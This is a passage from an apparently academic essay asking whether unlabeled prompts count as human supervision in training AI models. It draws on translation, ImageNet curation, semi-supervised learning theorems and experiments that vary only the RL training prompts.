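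Perez and colleagues tested how well they could choose a prompt's wording with only five labeled examples and no held-out examples. They used nine language models and 41 kinds of factual question, such as where a person was born, with an average of 12 candidate wordings for each kind. The wordings they chose were on average 5 to 7 percentage points less accurate than the best ones. Their gain in accuracy over an average wording was only 20% to 40% of the gain from the best wording.

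Perez and colleagues also examined ADAPET, then the leading few-shot method on a standard set of language tasks. When they chose two of its training settings without held-out examples, its average score fell from about 77 to 73, below two older methods it had appeared to beat. They recommended that researchers count all examples used to decide any aspect of learning, including those outside the training set.

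The experiment is a good model for testing dependence because it removes the uncounted input and measures how much performance drops. The rule is harder to apply to unlabeled prompts. The held-out examples had correct answers attached, so everyone already agreed that they were a form of supervision and argued about whether choosing a wording with them counted as using them. Sun and colleagues listed their prompts openly, but it is unclear whether those prompts are supervision.

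The rule better fits the three principles that Dromedary-2's developers wrote after reading the model's early responses. They used human judgments of outputs to design the training, which is close to what Perez and colleagues wanted authors to count.

### Shared spelling in unsupervised translation

Artetxe and colleagues reviewed research in which a model learns to connect two languages from separate texts in each, without translations. Researchers called this learning unsupervised, although many systems used links between the texts that a strict definition would rule out. Languages such as English and Spanish share an alphabet, numerals, many names and some identically spelled words, which can help a system match other words. Some researchers also used translated sentences to tune their systems, and many papers didn't describe the tuning.

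Researchers who matched individual words across languages regarded identical spellings as weak supervision, and some worked hard to avoid relying on them. But researchers who built full translation systems often relied on identical spellings and still called their systems unsupervised. The two Dromedary papers are inconsistent in a similar way, though they come from a single team.

Artetxe and colleagues said they didn't want to start a debate about terminology. They accepted general assumptions about language, such as that words with similar meanings occur in similar contexts, but considered a shared writing system a separate signal that authors should report. They worried that if comparisons ignore the signals each system uses, the systems with the most outside help will tend to rank first, and researchers will learn less about what is possible without that help.

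Shared spelling helps a translation system more than most prompts help a language model. If "Madrid" appears in both languages, the system can guess the translation from the spelling alone, so the input already contains part of the answer. A request for career ideas contains much less of its answer. The translation researchers also had a strict definition to measure departures against. Because alignment researchers have no agreed definition of minimal human supervision, the recommendation to list every signal is more useful to them than an argument about whether one paper broke the rules.

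### Selected photographs in ImageNet

Computer vision provides a closer parallel, because the disputed input there really has no labels. The most widely used version of ImageNet contains over a million photographs sorted into 1,000 categories. Many researchers trained models on the photographs without the category names and called this self-supervised learning. *ReCo* (2022), a paper on dividing images into meaningful regions, admits that its own unlabeled ImageNet data was not free from human involvement. Workers had checked that each photograph contained the category it was meant to show, and the effect of that selection remained after the labels were removed.

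Tian, Hénaff and van den Oord (2021) wrote in *Divide and Contrast* that such training is "not completely 'self-supervised'". When they used 95 million less carefully selected photographs from Flickr, a model's accuracy at recognizing ImageNet categories fell from 74.3% to 65.3%. Some of this fall may reflect the test, which favors a model trained on ImageNet's own photographs. They also devised a method of automatically sorting photographs into groups, training a separate model on each group, and then combining the models. With much longer training, this method reached 68.5%, against 67.0% for the best older method, so an algorithm could make up for a little of the missing human selection.

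*Demystifying Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning* (Purushwalkam and Gupta, 2020) had already suggested why selection might matter. The leading methods cut two random pieces from a photograph and train the model to treat them as similar. This makes sense if both pieces show the same dog. But in a photograph of a living room, one piece might show a couch and the other a refrigerator, and the model would learn to confuse them. Purushwalkam and Gupta trained one model on 118,000 whole scenes and another on 118,000 objects cropped from the same collection. The model trained on cropped objects scored higher at recognizing single objects (75.3 versus 71.9) but lower on whole scenes (59.6 versus 64.4).

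In *Revisiting Contrastive Methods for Unsupervised Learning of Visual Representations*, Van Gansbeke, Vandenhende and colleagues (2021) challenged the idea that these methods need pictures of single objects. They trained models on equal numbers of images from ImageNet and from COCO, which has more crowded scenes. When they froze the trained models and added only a simple classifier, each model did better on tests that resembled its training images. The ImageNet model led by 68.9% to 62.6% on pet breeds, and the COCO model led by 53.6% to 50.0% on scene types. When they trained the whole model further on a new task, the COCO model did as well as the ImageNet model or slightly better. This is good evidence that the methods don't need one centered object per photograph, but not that they can do without human selection, because people had selected the COCO images too.

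Results are still mixed in recent work with far more images. In a section titled "Training at Scale Without Supervision", *DINOv3* compares raw images from a pool of about 17 billion Instagram pictures with a selected mixture. Selection raised accuracy at identifying plant and animal species from 70.1% to 87.0%, but only from 70.3% to 72.8% on ObjectNet, a test with everyday objects in unusual positions. Algorithms did most of the selecting, but for part of the mixture they retrieved images similar to those in existing datasets, and ImageNet alone supplied a tenth of the training batches.

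Yang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *In Pursuit of Pixel Supervision for Visual Pre-training*, objected that this kind of selection fits a model too closely to familiar tests. They trained a model, Pixio, on two billion web images, favoring those that an earlier version had reconstructed poorly. Pixio matched or beat a somewhat larger DINOv3 model on several tasks, including judging distances in indoor photographs. It did slightly worse in one comparison on driving scenes, which Yang and colleagues attribute to the lack of extra street photographs in its training data. They don't claim to have removed human influence entirely, since people still decide what to photograph.

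*Vision Pretraining for Dense Spatial Perception* (2026) likewise credits the training objective, rather than better data, for a model that matches or surpasses rivals trained on more elaborately selected images. However, about five-sixths of the model's 161 million training images came from searches for pictures similar to those in existing datasets. A better objective can reduce the advantage of careful selection, but these results don't show what would happen without any human selection.

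The comparison between prompts and photographs is uncertain. A prompt may have less influence on the model, because image models of this kind learn from the photograph itself, whereas developers usually train an assistant on its response and not on the prompt. But a prompt may also have more influence, because the user can describe in words what the answer should contain, which isn't possible with a photograph.

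The amount of human checking also varies. Workers compared each ImageNet photograph with a category, but nobody checked the ShareGPT prompts this way, which makes them more like the photographs from Flickr. The red-teaming prompts for *Constitutional AI* are closer to ImageNet, because crowdworkers wrote them to fit a category the researchers had chosen.

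## What inputs alone can reveal about the right outputs

Under the information test, unlabeled prompts count as supervision only if they reduce uncertainty about how an assistant should behave. Researchers in semi-supervised learning, which trains models on a few labeled inputs and many unlabeled ones, have long studied whether inputs alone can reduce uncertainty about the right outputs. Their theorems mostly concern sorting inputs into categories, which is far simpler than writing responses. But the theorems identify the assumptions under which unlabeled inputs help, and some of those assumptions are plausible for prompts.

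### When inputs leave beliefs unchanged

Let x be an input, such as a prompt, and y the right output for it. P(x) is the probability that x occurs, so for an assistant it describes the distribution of prompts. P(y | x) is the probability that y is the right output given x. Both have unknown parameters, μ for P(x) and θ for P(y | x). For example, a developer might not know how many users will ask about medicine, which is part of μ, or whether the assistant should state doses, which is part of θ.

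Seeger, in *Input-dependent Regularization of Conditional Density Models*, showed that unlabeled inputs are useless to a learner whose prior beliefs treat θ and μ as independent, so that P(θ, μ) = P(θ)P(μ). Suppose the learner sees a set of unlabeled inputs, X. By Bayes' rule,

P(θ, μ | X) = P(X | μ) P(μ) P(θ) / P(X).

The term P(X | μ) doesn't contain θ, because only μ affects which inputs occur. Adding up over all possible values of μ turns P(X | μ)P(μ) into P(X), which cancels, and leaves

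P(θ | X) = P(θ).

Seeing X leaves the learner's beliefs about θ unchanged. The mutual information I(θ; X), which is the average amount by which seeing X reduces uncertainty about θ, is therefore zero. Labeled examples would change the learner's beliefs about θ, but the unlabeled inputs would still add nothing, and neither would exact knowledge of μ. A developer with such beliefs could read a million questions about medicine and learn nothing about whether the assistant should state doses.

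Seeger doubted that the independence assumption suits many real tasks. The developer might learn from the prompts that most users are children, and would then probably think again about doses. If beliefs about θ depend on μ in this way, the result becomes

P(θ | X) = ∫ P(θ | μ) P(μ | X) dμ.

P(θ | μ) is what the learner would believe about θ if μ were known. The integral averages these beliefs over μ, giving more weight to values that are more plausible given X. Inputs can now change beliefs about outputs, but only through a link that the learner already assumed.

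A method called co-training uses such a link to learn from unlabeled web pages. It can classify a page using either the words on it or the words in hyperlinks pointing to it. If each set of words is enough to classify the page correctly, two classifiers that disagree about an unlabeled page can't both be right, and the method can discard that pair without knowing the page's category. Seeger showed that this amounts to Bayesian learning in which beliefs about the inputs and the right outputs are linked to each other. He also warned that unlabeled data can do harm when a rigid, mistaken assumption rules out the truth in advance. More unlabeled data then usually make the mistake worse.

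### Errors that depend on the mix of inputs

A learner may want to know P(x) even when it reveals nothing about θ. As Mey and Loog (2020), in *Semi-Supervised Learning and Improved Generalization*, point out, the aim is usually to keep the total error low, and this is an average over inputs:

R(h) = E[ℓ(h(x), y)].

Here h is the rule the learner adopts, ℓ is the penalty for producing h(x) when the right output is y, and E is the average over the inputs and outputs that actually occur. A learner that can't get every input right can use P(x) to decide which mistakes to accept.

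Suppose a developer already knows that coding questions need short answers and career questions need long ones, but the model can learn only one length. If 90% of prompts are about code and the rest are about careers, short answers will be wrong for 10% of prompts and long ones for 90%. The developer can then use unlabeled prompts to choose the length, even though they contain no information about the right length for either kind of question.

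Mey and Loog describe a method by Sokolovska and colleagues that uses P(x) in this way. It weights each labeled example by how common its input is overall, instead of how often that input was labeled. With many labels, this is more accurate than the standard method only if the model is misspecified, meaning that no setting of its parameters reproduces P(y | x) exactly. A model that can reproduce it exactly doesn't have to fit some inputs worse to fit others better, and the standard method is then already as accurate as possible.

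Language models can learn far more than one length, but developers train assistants for a limited time and penalize them for drifting from their starting point, so the models will probably compromise between kinds of prompt. The reply therefore weakens the negative result in practice. It also shows that two of the earlier meanings of supervision differ, because prompts can give a developer control over the model without giving any information about the right response.

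### Naming what a model already distinguishes

In 1995 Vittorio Castelli and Thomas Cover analyzed a case in which unlabeled data provide nearly all the information needed to classify inputs. Each input belongs to one of two classes, and the classes overlap, so even the best possible rule makes some mistakes. The learner sees unlimited unlabeled inputs, and Castelli and Cover assumed that only one pair of classes could have produced these inputs. The learner can therefore work out exactly what the two classes look like, but not which is "yes" and which is "no".

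Without labels the learner has to guess the names, and its error rate is 1/2. It then receives one labeled input. With probability 1 − R the label agrees with the best rule, in which case the learner names the classes correctly and its future error rate is R. With probability R the input is one of the exceptions, the learner swaps the names, and its error rate is 1 − R. On average the error rate is

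(1 − R)R + R(1 − R) = 2R(1 − R).

If R is 0.1, the first label cuts the error rate from 0.5 to 0.18, which removes four-fifths of the avoidable error. Further labels help mainly because the first one may be wrong. With a majority vote, three labels reduce the error rate to about 0.122 and five to about 0.107.

There are c! (c × (c − 1) × … × 1) ways to assign the names to c classes, so two classes have two possible assignments and ten have 3,628,800. Even with ten classes, the learner needs far fewer labels than it would need to discover the classes from labels alone.

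Self-alignment resembles this case. A base model learns from web pages to distinguish polite text from rude text and careful answers from careless ones, but nobody has told it which kind an assistant should write. One could see the 16 principles and five worked examples behind Dromedary as names for distinctions the base model could already make. This would explain how so little text could change the model's behavior so much. It would also mean that the prompts deserve little credit, since the model learned the distinctions from web pages and got the names for them from the principles.

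The comparison is imperfect because a base model's knowledge doesn't come from inputs alone. Web pages contain answers as well as questions. The assumption that the data fit only one pair of classes is also hard to satisfy. In *A Taxonomy for Semi-Supervised Learning Methods*, Seeger (2009) calls the conditions fairly unrealistic and says it is unclear how to meet them even when P(x) is known exactly.

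Sinha and Belkin, in *The Value of Labeled and Unlabeled Examples when the Model is Imperfect*, studied learners whose model of the classes is slightly wrong. Labels reduce the avoidable error exponentially fast only until it is about the size of ε, the distance between the true classes and the closest ones the learner can represent. After that, the learner needs another method, and the avoidable error shrinks in proportion to 1/√l, where l is the number of labels, so halving it takes four times as many labels. Extra unlabeled data don't restore the faster rate, because the learner has already found the best classes it can represent.

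Principles may work similarly, settling broad distinctions with little supervision but leaving finer ones open. Sun and colleagues found that the version of Dromedary trained under the 16 principles gave answers that were too short and sometimes recited passages from Wikipedia without addressing the question, so they added an instruction to write longer answers. The base model could evidently write at length, but the principles had not been enough to make it do so. There was also more to decide than in Castelli and Cover's problem, where the learner knows from the start that only the names of the classes are missing.

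### How many labels the input distribution can save

In *Does Unlabeled Data Provably Help?*, Ben-David, Lu and Pál asked how much unlabeled data helps without favorable assumptions about the labels. They gave one learner perfect knowledge of the input distribution P(x), which is more than any finite set of unlabeled inputs could provide. They compared the number of labels it needed in the worst case with the number needed by a learner that knew only its labeled examples.

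Ben-David and his colleagues studied simple tasks on a number line, such as finding the cutoff above which the right answer changes from no to yes. When the inputs had a smooth distribution, knowing that distribution reduced the number of labels needed by at most a constant factor, such as 2. They conjectured that a similar limit applied to every kind of rule and every distribution.

They also tested the common idea that the boundary between two categories should lie where inputs are scarce, and found that it can fail. Suppose the "no" inputs form a bell curve centered on 0 and the "yes" inputs form one centered on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. The best boundary is at 1, halfway between the centers, but inputs are most common there, so a learner looking for a gap would avoid it. In another of their examples, putting the boundary where inputs are scarcest gives twice the lowest achievable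 error. The method fails in both cases even though each category forms a single clump, roughly as the method assumes.

The general conjecture is false. Darnstädt, Simon and Szörényi (2013) describe a class of rules, taken from earlier work, that a learner can learn only if it knows P(x). The class is infinitely flexible, meaning that for any number n, it can fit every pattern of labels on some set of n inputs. For classes with finite flexibility, the saving from knowing P(x) has a limit, which rises with the class's flexibility.

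Golovnev, Pál and Szörényi (2019), in *The information-theoretic value of unlabeled data in semi-supervised learning*, measured how much unlabeled data can reduce the number of labels needed in a simple case. Each input has n features that are either present or absent, and the right answer is yes whenever one particular feature, unknown to the learner, is present. Suppose one feature occurs in half of all inputs and each of the others in 1%. Rules based on the rare features almost always give the answer no, so they are nearly interchangeable.

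A learner that knows P(x) therefore has only two rules to tell apart, one based on the common feature and one based on any rare feature, so the number of labels it needs doesn't depend on n. Without that knowledge, the number of labels must grow in proportion to the logarithm of n, because with few labels some irrelevant feature is likely to match them by chance. Golovnev and his colleagues also proved that knowing P(x) saves no labels if every possible rule is allowed. If any prompt could call for any answer, a learner can't use its knowledge of which prompts are common to infer the answers to unlabeled ones.

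Knowing P(x) is also different from having a large sample of inputs. Darnstädt and his colleagues note that the class of rules they took from earlier work is no longer learnable when the learner has only a finite unlabeled sample. Göpfert, Ben-David and colleagues (2019) proved more generally, in *When can unlabeled data improve the learning rate?*, that no finite number of unlabeled inputs can make an unlearnable problem learnable. But they also constructed problems in which a finite sample helps a lot. In one, the avoidable error falls in proportion to 1/ℓ instead of 1/√ℓ, where ℓ is the number of labels. Ignoring constants, 100 labels would then achieve what otherwise takes 10,000.

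*Semi-Supervised Learning* (Zhu, 2020) gives the most favorable of these results, for problems in which the same parameters shape both the inputs and the labels. Under certain conditions, unlabeled inputs then improve the rate of learning as much as labeled ones do. With n labeled examples alone, the avoidable error shrinks in proportion to 1/n. If the learner also has about n² unlabeled inputs, the avoidable error shrinks in proportion to 1/n². Such problems are the opposite of Seeger's first case, since there is no separate θ that the inputs could be uninformative about.

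The benefit can thus range from nothing to almost everything, depending mainly on how closely inputs and outputs are connected and whether the learner knows the connection. The particular factors don't carry over to assistants, because these theorems concern learners that begin with much less knowledge than a base model. But the theorems do count against any general claim that unlabeled prompts must be uninformative, or that enough of them must amount to supervision.

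### Prompts chosen with the answer in mind

Inputs and the right outputs are likely to be strongly connected when people choose inputs because of the outputs they expect. Mey and Loog report that Schölkopf and colleagues drew a related distinction between cases where inputs cause outputs and cases where outputs cause inputs. If smoking causes an illness, knowing how many people smoke doesn't show how dangerous smoking is. But an illness causes its symptoms, so patterns in patients' symptoms can help a doctor recognize separate illnesses before anyone has named them.

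The desired behavior can influence a prompt, even though the prompt normally comes before its response and so looks more like a cause, such as smoking, than a symptom. A teacher who writes an exam question usually has the answer in mind first, and an annotator who writes prompts for an assistant may likewise start with an idea of what the assistant should be able to do. The desired behavior then helps determine which prompts are written, so θ affects P(x) and the negative result no longer applies.

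In 2001, the cognitive scientists Joshua Tenenbaum and Thomas Griffiths described this difference in work on how people generalize from a few examples. Under what they called strong sampling, someone draws examples from the set the learner is trying to identify. Under weak sampling, the examples come from all possible inputs, whether or not they belong to the set.

Suppose a developer sees three prompts, which ask for a cover letter, an apology and a wedding speech. The assistant might be meant for a set of 10 writing tasks, or for a set of 100 everyday tasks that includes those 10. If someone drew the prompts at random from the tasks that the assistant should handle, each prompt had a probability of 1/10 under the narrow set and 1/100 under the broad one. For all three together,

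(1/10)³ / (1/100)³ = 1,000.

The three prompts are 1,000 times more likely under the narrow set than under the broad one. The broad set is still possible, but all three draws would have to land among the same 10 tasks by chance. A developer who thought the broad set 100 times more likely before seeing the prompts would now think the narrow one 10 times more likely. If the narrow set doesn't include tax help, a single request for it would rule that set out.

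Now suppose that someone drew the three prompts at random from all N inputs people might type. Their probability is (1/N)³ whichever set is right, so the ratio is 1 and the developer has no reason to prefer either set. Being told that the assistant should handle all three prompts wouldn't help, because both sets contain them. The prompts are the same in both cases, so the evidence comes from knowing how someone chose them.

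Real collections are somewhere in between. Contractors who invent requests for an assistant come close to strong sampling, although they probably favor tasks that are easy to think of. Chatbot users ask for help they need and expect the chatbot to be able to give, so their requests show what people want but not always what the developer wants. Some will ask for things the assistant should refuse.

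The same prompt can support opposite conclusions about the right output, depending on why it was collected. A question about getting into a neighbor's wifi is some evidence that the assistant should help with such requests if it comes from a list of tasks for the assistant, but it is evidence for caution if it comes from a red-teaming set that crowdworkers wrote to provoke harmful answers. A developer who mixes the two sets without recording each prompt's source loses this information, even though the text of the prompts is unchanged.

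The calculation also assumes that the prompts are drawn independently, but ten near-identical prompts from one user are hardly better evidence than one. The sets in the example cover only which tasks the assistant should handle, not how a good wedding speech should sound.

The model may also learn little of this information. Neither supervised fine-tuning nor reinforcement learning explicitly compares explanations of why the training set contains some prompts and not others. A developer who reads the prompts can make that comparison, and may write better principles as a result. The 1,000 to 1 ratio therefore measures what an ideal reader could infer, and ordinary training may capture much less.

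### Counting in bits

If supervision means information, we can try to measure it in bits. One bit is the information needed to settle a question with two equally likely answers. A preference between two responses therefore carries at most one bit. The 160,000 human preferences used for Dromedary-2's reward model carry at most 160,000 bits, about as much as 20,000 characters of ordinary computer text.

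A choice between two responses provides at most one bit of information, and most choices provide less. At the 73% rate of agreement among InstructGPT's contractors, one contractor's choice provides only about 0.16 bits about what another would choose, if each response in a pair is equally likely to be preferred. Ranking several responses provides more information than a single choice, but less than one bit per pair. A ranking of nine responses yields 36 pairs but at most 18.5 bits, because the order of many pairs follows from the order of others. For example, if A ranks above B and B ranks above C, then A must rank above C.

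A prompt contains many more bits than a preference. Claude Shannon estimated in 1951 that English text carries roughly one bit per letter after accounting for its predictability. By that estimate, the request for five ideas about regaining enthusiasm for a career carries around 60 bits. But most of those bits concern what this user wants to discuss, so they reveal little about how an assistant should behave in general.

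The relevant quantity is again I(θ; X), which can be written as

I(θ; X) = H(X) − H(X | θ).

H(X) is the uncertainty about the prompts, in bits, for someone who doesn't know how the assistant should behave, and H(X | θ) is the uncertainty left once they know. The difference is large only if knowing the wanted behavior makes the prompts much easier to predict. When θ and μ are independent, knowing the wanted behavior doesn't help predict the prompts, so the difference is zero however long the prompts are.

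In the example with two sets of tasks, a developer who considers the sets equally likely starts with one bit of uncertainty about which is right. Under strong sampling, the three prompts reduce this to about 0.01 bits. Together they are about as informative as one perfectly reliable answer to the question "Is this assistant only for writing?", even though their text could easily contain hundreds of bits.

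The number of bits in a signal is also a poor measure of its influence. One bit can decide between two short answers or between two entire ways of behaving, depending on what the model has already learned. A short principle can therefore have a large effect on a base model trained on millions of polite and rude conversations, but would have none on an untrained model.

Sun and colleagues say in a footnote that they hope a wider group will eventually revise Dromedary's principles. They argue that the "small number of bits of information involved" justifies examining those bits thoroughly. The principles and worked examples take up a little over 1,700 tokens, so a committee could discuss them word by word in an afternoon.

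No committee could examine Dromedary-2's prompts that way. Even if they averaged only ten tokens each, the 150,000 prompts from its four main collections would total 1.5 million tokens, nearly 900 times the length of the first Dromedary's principles and examples. Even if only one token in a thousand were relevant to how the assistant should behave, the prompts would contain almost as much text about behavior as the principles and examples did, provided the relevant tokens didn't merely repeat one another.

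## How prompts decide where training is applied

Suppose two teams start from the same model and use the same reward model, but one trains on career questions and the other on requests for code. The finished models will differ, although neither team has added a label or a principle, because the prompts determine which situations the model is trained on and how much weight each one gets. A developer could steer a model by choosing its prompts without changing its supervision count, so the size of the effect matters.

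### The best response to a single prompt

The formula given earlier for reinforcement learning scores one response. Averaged over responses and prompts, the quantity to maximize is

J(π) = Σₓ p(x) { E[r(x, y)] − β E[log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x))] }.

Here p(x) is the share of training prompts that are prompt x, and the prompt distribution enters the objective only through this term. E is the average over the responses y that the model in training, π, gives to x. The second average is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the model's responses to x have moved from those of the starting model, π₀. Sun and colleagues trained Dromedary-2 with an objective of this form. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2024) used one to compare ways of learning from preferences.

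Imagine an unlimited model that can adjust its responses to each prompt without affecting its responses to any other. It can then maximize each expression in braces separately. The best distribution of responses to prompt x is

π*(y | x) = π₀(y | x) exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. To check this, solve the equation for r(x, y) and substitute the result into the braces, which gives

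β log Z(x) − β E[log(π(y | x) / π*(y | x))].

The first term doesn't depend on the model being trained. The average in the second term is another KL divergence, which is never negative and is zero only when π and π* are the same. The model therefore does best by responding exactly as π* does.

The optimal policy π* does not depend on the prompt distribution p(x). Suppose the starting model gives a short answer to the career prompt 80% of the time and a detailed one 20% of the time, the reward model scores the detailed answer two points higher, and β is 1. Training multiplies the odds of a detailed answer by e², or about 7.4, which raises its probability from 20% to about 65%. This probability is the same whether the career prompt makes up a tenth of the training set or a millionth.

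If a prompt never occurs, its p(x) is zero and its term disappears from the sum, so the model's response to it doesn't affect the sum. For an unlimited model, it matters which prompts the training set covers, but not how often each one occurs.

### Why frequency still matters

Real models use one set of parameters for all their responses. Suppose a single setting, a, controls how cautious an assistant is, from 0 to 1. A share p of the prompts calls for full caution and the rest call for none. If squared error stands in for lost reward, the average loss is

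L(a) = p(a − 1)² + (1 − p)a².

The slope of the loss is 2(a − p), where a is the setting and p is the share of prompts that call for caution, so the loss is lowest at a = p. If the developer raises that share from 10% to 40%, the setting moves from 0.1 to 0.4, even though the right response to each prompt hasn't changed.

The relationship is smooth because the error is squared. With absolute error, the best setting stays at 0 until half the prompts call for caution, then jumps to 1. A developer who adds such prompts might see no change for a long time and then a sudden one.

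If the model can distinguish the two kinds of prompt, it can learn a separate setting for each, and p drops out again. Large language models can distinguish a request for a poem from a request for code, so a single shared setting poorly describes how they handle those requests. It fits better when prompts look alike but call for different responses, such as questions about doses from nurses and from children.

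Frequency also matters when training is short, even if the settings are separate. Suppose two settings both start at 0 and should reach 1, and training moves each one in proportion to the slope of its share of the loss. After an amount of training t, the setting for a kind of prompt with share p has reached

a(t) = 1 − e^(−2pt).

At t = 1, training has covered about 83% of the distance for a kind of prompt that makes up 90% of the total, and 18% for one that makes up 10%. By t = 20, it has covered more than 98% for both. Frequency here affects how fast the model learns but not the final result. In practice, developers may stop training early. Ivison and colleagues made only one pass through their prompts because further passes didn't improve the results and sometimes caused training to collapse.

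Finally, users type prompts that aren't in the training set. The training objective doesn't score responses to these prompts, so the responses depend on how the model generalizes. A model trained to refuse many requests about break-ins might also refuse a locksmith, and one trained to help many locksmiths might help a burglar. No simple formula predicts how far these effects spread, so researchers have to measure them in experiments.

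### Prompts that teach nothing at the moment

A common training method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), has the model write several responses to each prompt and compares each response's reward with the group's average. If all the rewards are equal, the prompt provides no training signal. *Train at Moving Edge* (2026) calls a prompt effective only if the rewards in its group differ, and uses groups of eight responses.

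Suppose each response is simply right or wrong, and the model has probability q of being right. All eight responses then receive the same reward with probability

q⁸ + (1 − q)⁸.

This is under 1% when q is 0.5, but 43% when q is 0.9 and 92% when q is 0.99. A prompt that is far too easy or far too hard can therefore occur often and still have almost no effect. *Small Generalizable Prompt Predictive Models Can Steer Efficient RL Post-Training* (2026) describes prompts of intermediate difficulty as more informative. It proposes predicting difficulty with a small model, because measuring difficulty directly means generating responses to many prompts that the developer then discards.

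The choice of prompts can substantially affect results. *Not All Prompts Are Equal* (2026) estimated the usefulness of training prompts for a model that works with images and text. The model reached 44.85% accuracy after training on the more useful prompts and 39.55% after training on less useful ones. Including prompts with almost no estimated usefulness lowered accuracy by about four percentage points. *Train at Moving Edge* followed 515 prompts through training and found that their usefulness changed as the model did, so such estimates go out of date.

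Much of this work uses problems with known answers, so the prompts have labels by the time training starts. But selecting prompts doesn't always require labels. *Training-Free Prompt Selection for Efficient Reinforcement Learning With Partial Rollouts* (2026) starts with a pool of unlabeled prompts and has the model write the opening of one response to each. It then measures how much more probable each opening is with its prompt than without it, and keeps the prompts with the largest differences.

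An algorithm can decide where to apply training without anyone reading the prompts. This weakens the case for counting prompt selection as human supervision, though people may still have written the prompts and set the rule for choosing among them.

### Experiments that changed only the prompts

Ivison and colleagues tested the effect of unlabeled prompts directly. They started with TÜLU 2, a 13-billion-parameter assistant, and changed the prompts used in reinforcement learning while keeping each reward model fixed. Before this training, TÜLU 2 correctly answered 46% of the questions in GSM8k, a test of grade-school mathematics.

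The researchers compared three sources of prompts: GSM8k's own training questions, mathematical prompts from several collections, and a random sample from the varied UltraFeedback collection. They used no reference answers. With the GSM8k questions and a 70-billion-parameter reward model, accuracy rose to 62%.

Most of that 16-point gain didn't require matching prompts. Training on 60,908 generic UltraFeedback prompts raised accuracy to as much as 58%, and training on the GSM8k questions raised it only about four points higher. This comparison may understate the value of the GSM8k questions, because the generic run used more prompts. The result still passes the control test, since the researchers aimed for better mathematics and got it by choosing prompts.

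The effect of the prompts also depended on the reward model. A smaller reward model, trained only on UltraFeedback, gave worse results when the prompts came from any other source. Training on relevant prompts doesn't help much if the reward model can't score the answers accurately.

Ivison and colleagues then tried to improve the assistant overall by mixing extra mathematics and coding prompts into UltraFeedback. To find these prompts, they used a larger version of TÜLU 2 to tag prompts from UltraFeedback, WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M by type of task. They removed unclear prompts and checked a small portion of the rest by hand. The mixture was the same size as the original set, so the new prompts replaced some of the old ones.

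The average score across 11 tests fell slightly with all four reward models. With the best reward model, it fell from 62.8 to 62.4, and accuracy on GSM8k fell from 58% to 56.5%. Ivison and colleagues suggest that UltraFeedback was already diverse enough, and that shifting training away from other tasks slightly hurt performance.

That explanation doesn't fit the version based on Llama 3, a newer model from Meta. Its average fell from 65.8 to 58.9 with the mixed prompts, and its reasoning score, which includes mathematics, fell from 60.8 to 40.6. If the extra mathematics prompts had only taken practice away from other tasks, the reasoning score probably wouldn't have fallen so far. The training may have become unstable, so this single result is weak evidence about the prompts.

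Of the four factors they studied, Ivison and colleagues ranked targeted prompts last, behind the quality of the preference data, the training algorithm and the reward model. A more recent experiment found a larger effect. Bhaskar, Ye and Chen (2025), in *Language Models that Think, Chat Better*, trained a version of Llama-3.1-8B to reason before answering, using the same starting model and reward model with three sets of prompts:

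| Prompts used in reinforcement learning | Chat (average of three tests) | Creative writing | Less common facts | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversational prompts from WildChat | 35.4 | 80.9 | 30.3 | 61.7 |
| UltraFeedback | 32.2 | 78.0 | 33.3 | 50.7 |
| Random sample from Tülu 3's training data | 25.5 | 76.4 | 31.0 | 59.5 |

Bhaskar and colleagues attribute the random sample's low chat score to its many mathematics problems and jailbreak attempts (prompts meant to get around a model's safety training). They consider UltraFeedback's prompts too simple. The best and worst prompt sets for chat differ by 9.9 points, about three times the gain from having the model reason before answering, which was the paper's main subject.

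The choice of reward model mattered even more. With the WildChat prompts, the chat average ranged from 14.8 with the weakest of three reward models to 39.0 with the strongest. All three sets of prompts improved on the starting model's score of 11.5, and even the poorly matched sample produced more than half of the best set's gain. Similarly, generic prompts had produced most of the gain on GSM8k.

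The winning prompts had an advantage on the chat tests. The largest gap was on WildBench, which, like WildChat, uses tasks from real users. WildBench also has more influence on the average because its scores run from −100 to 100, while those of the other two tests run from 0 to 100. The UltraFeedback prompts gave the best result on less common facts.

Ivison and colleagues found a similar pattern when they trained separate models on parts of UltraFeedback from different sources. They used direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from preference labels without a separate reward model. Five of the six sources produced the highest score in at least one category. Prompts from ShareGPT gave the best result for following instructions and the worst for safety.

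The sixth source was TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods. Training on its prompts lowered the truthfulness score from 56.6 to 55.7, so prompts that match the test don't guarantee improvement, though this set had only 811 examples. The sources also differed in size and preference labels, so this comparison isolates the effect of prompts less well than the reinforcement-learning experiments do.

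### Which principles the model practices

Under self-alignment, prompts can also determine how often the model trains on each principle. The first Dromedary's training data came from a base model that listed which of the 16 principles applied to a prompt before answering it. Sun and colleagues found that ordinary prompts mainly triggered the principles about reasoning, working step by step and being creative. Harder prompts more often triggered those about reciting relevant knowledge and giving balanced perspectives.

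The difficult prompts supplied 67,250 of the pairs in the first round of training, or about 26%. If s is that share, and a principle applies to a fraction u of difficult prompts and v of ordinary ones, its overall rate of use is

su + (1 − s)v.

Suppose a principle applies to 40% of difficult prompts and 5% of ordinary ones. With Dromedary's mixture of the two, it would appear in about 14% of the training examples. Without the difficult prompts, it would appear in only 5%, about a third of that share, even though the written list and the number of principles counted as supervision would be the same.

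Sun and colleagues' comparison shows which principles the base model used, but not how a different mixture of prompts would have changed the finished assistant. The model might have learned some principles from only a few examples, in which case more would have made little difference. The mixture is more likely to matter for principles that conflict. A principle that favors creativity and one that favors reciting established knowledge may call for different answers to the same question, and the model has to learn from examples which to follow.

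Dromedary-2's developers controlled this more directly by making the probability of sampling some principles depend on the type of prompt. The type of prompt then affects r(x, y) as well as p(x) in the objective. Adding red-teaming prompts trains the model more on those requests and also makes the reward model apply the ethical principle more often.

Sun and colleagues list the random choice of principles for general prompts among the method's limitations, because a principle that suits one problem may be of little use for another. They suggest that future systems choose principles to fit the task. The 14 principles for reinforcement learning don't fully specify what the model was rewarded for, because that also depends on which prompts, and how many prompts, each principle applied to.

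### When additional prompts do harm

If prompts determine where training is applied, adding more of them can extend training to situations where the response source is unreliable. Oliver, Odena and colleagues (2018) showed this with images in *Realistic Evaluation of Deep Semi-Supervised Learning Algorithms*. They trained models to recognize six kinds of animal from 400 labeled pictures of each, along with unlabeled pictures from four categories, and varied how many of those four were among the six.

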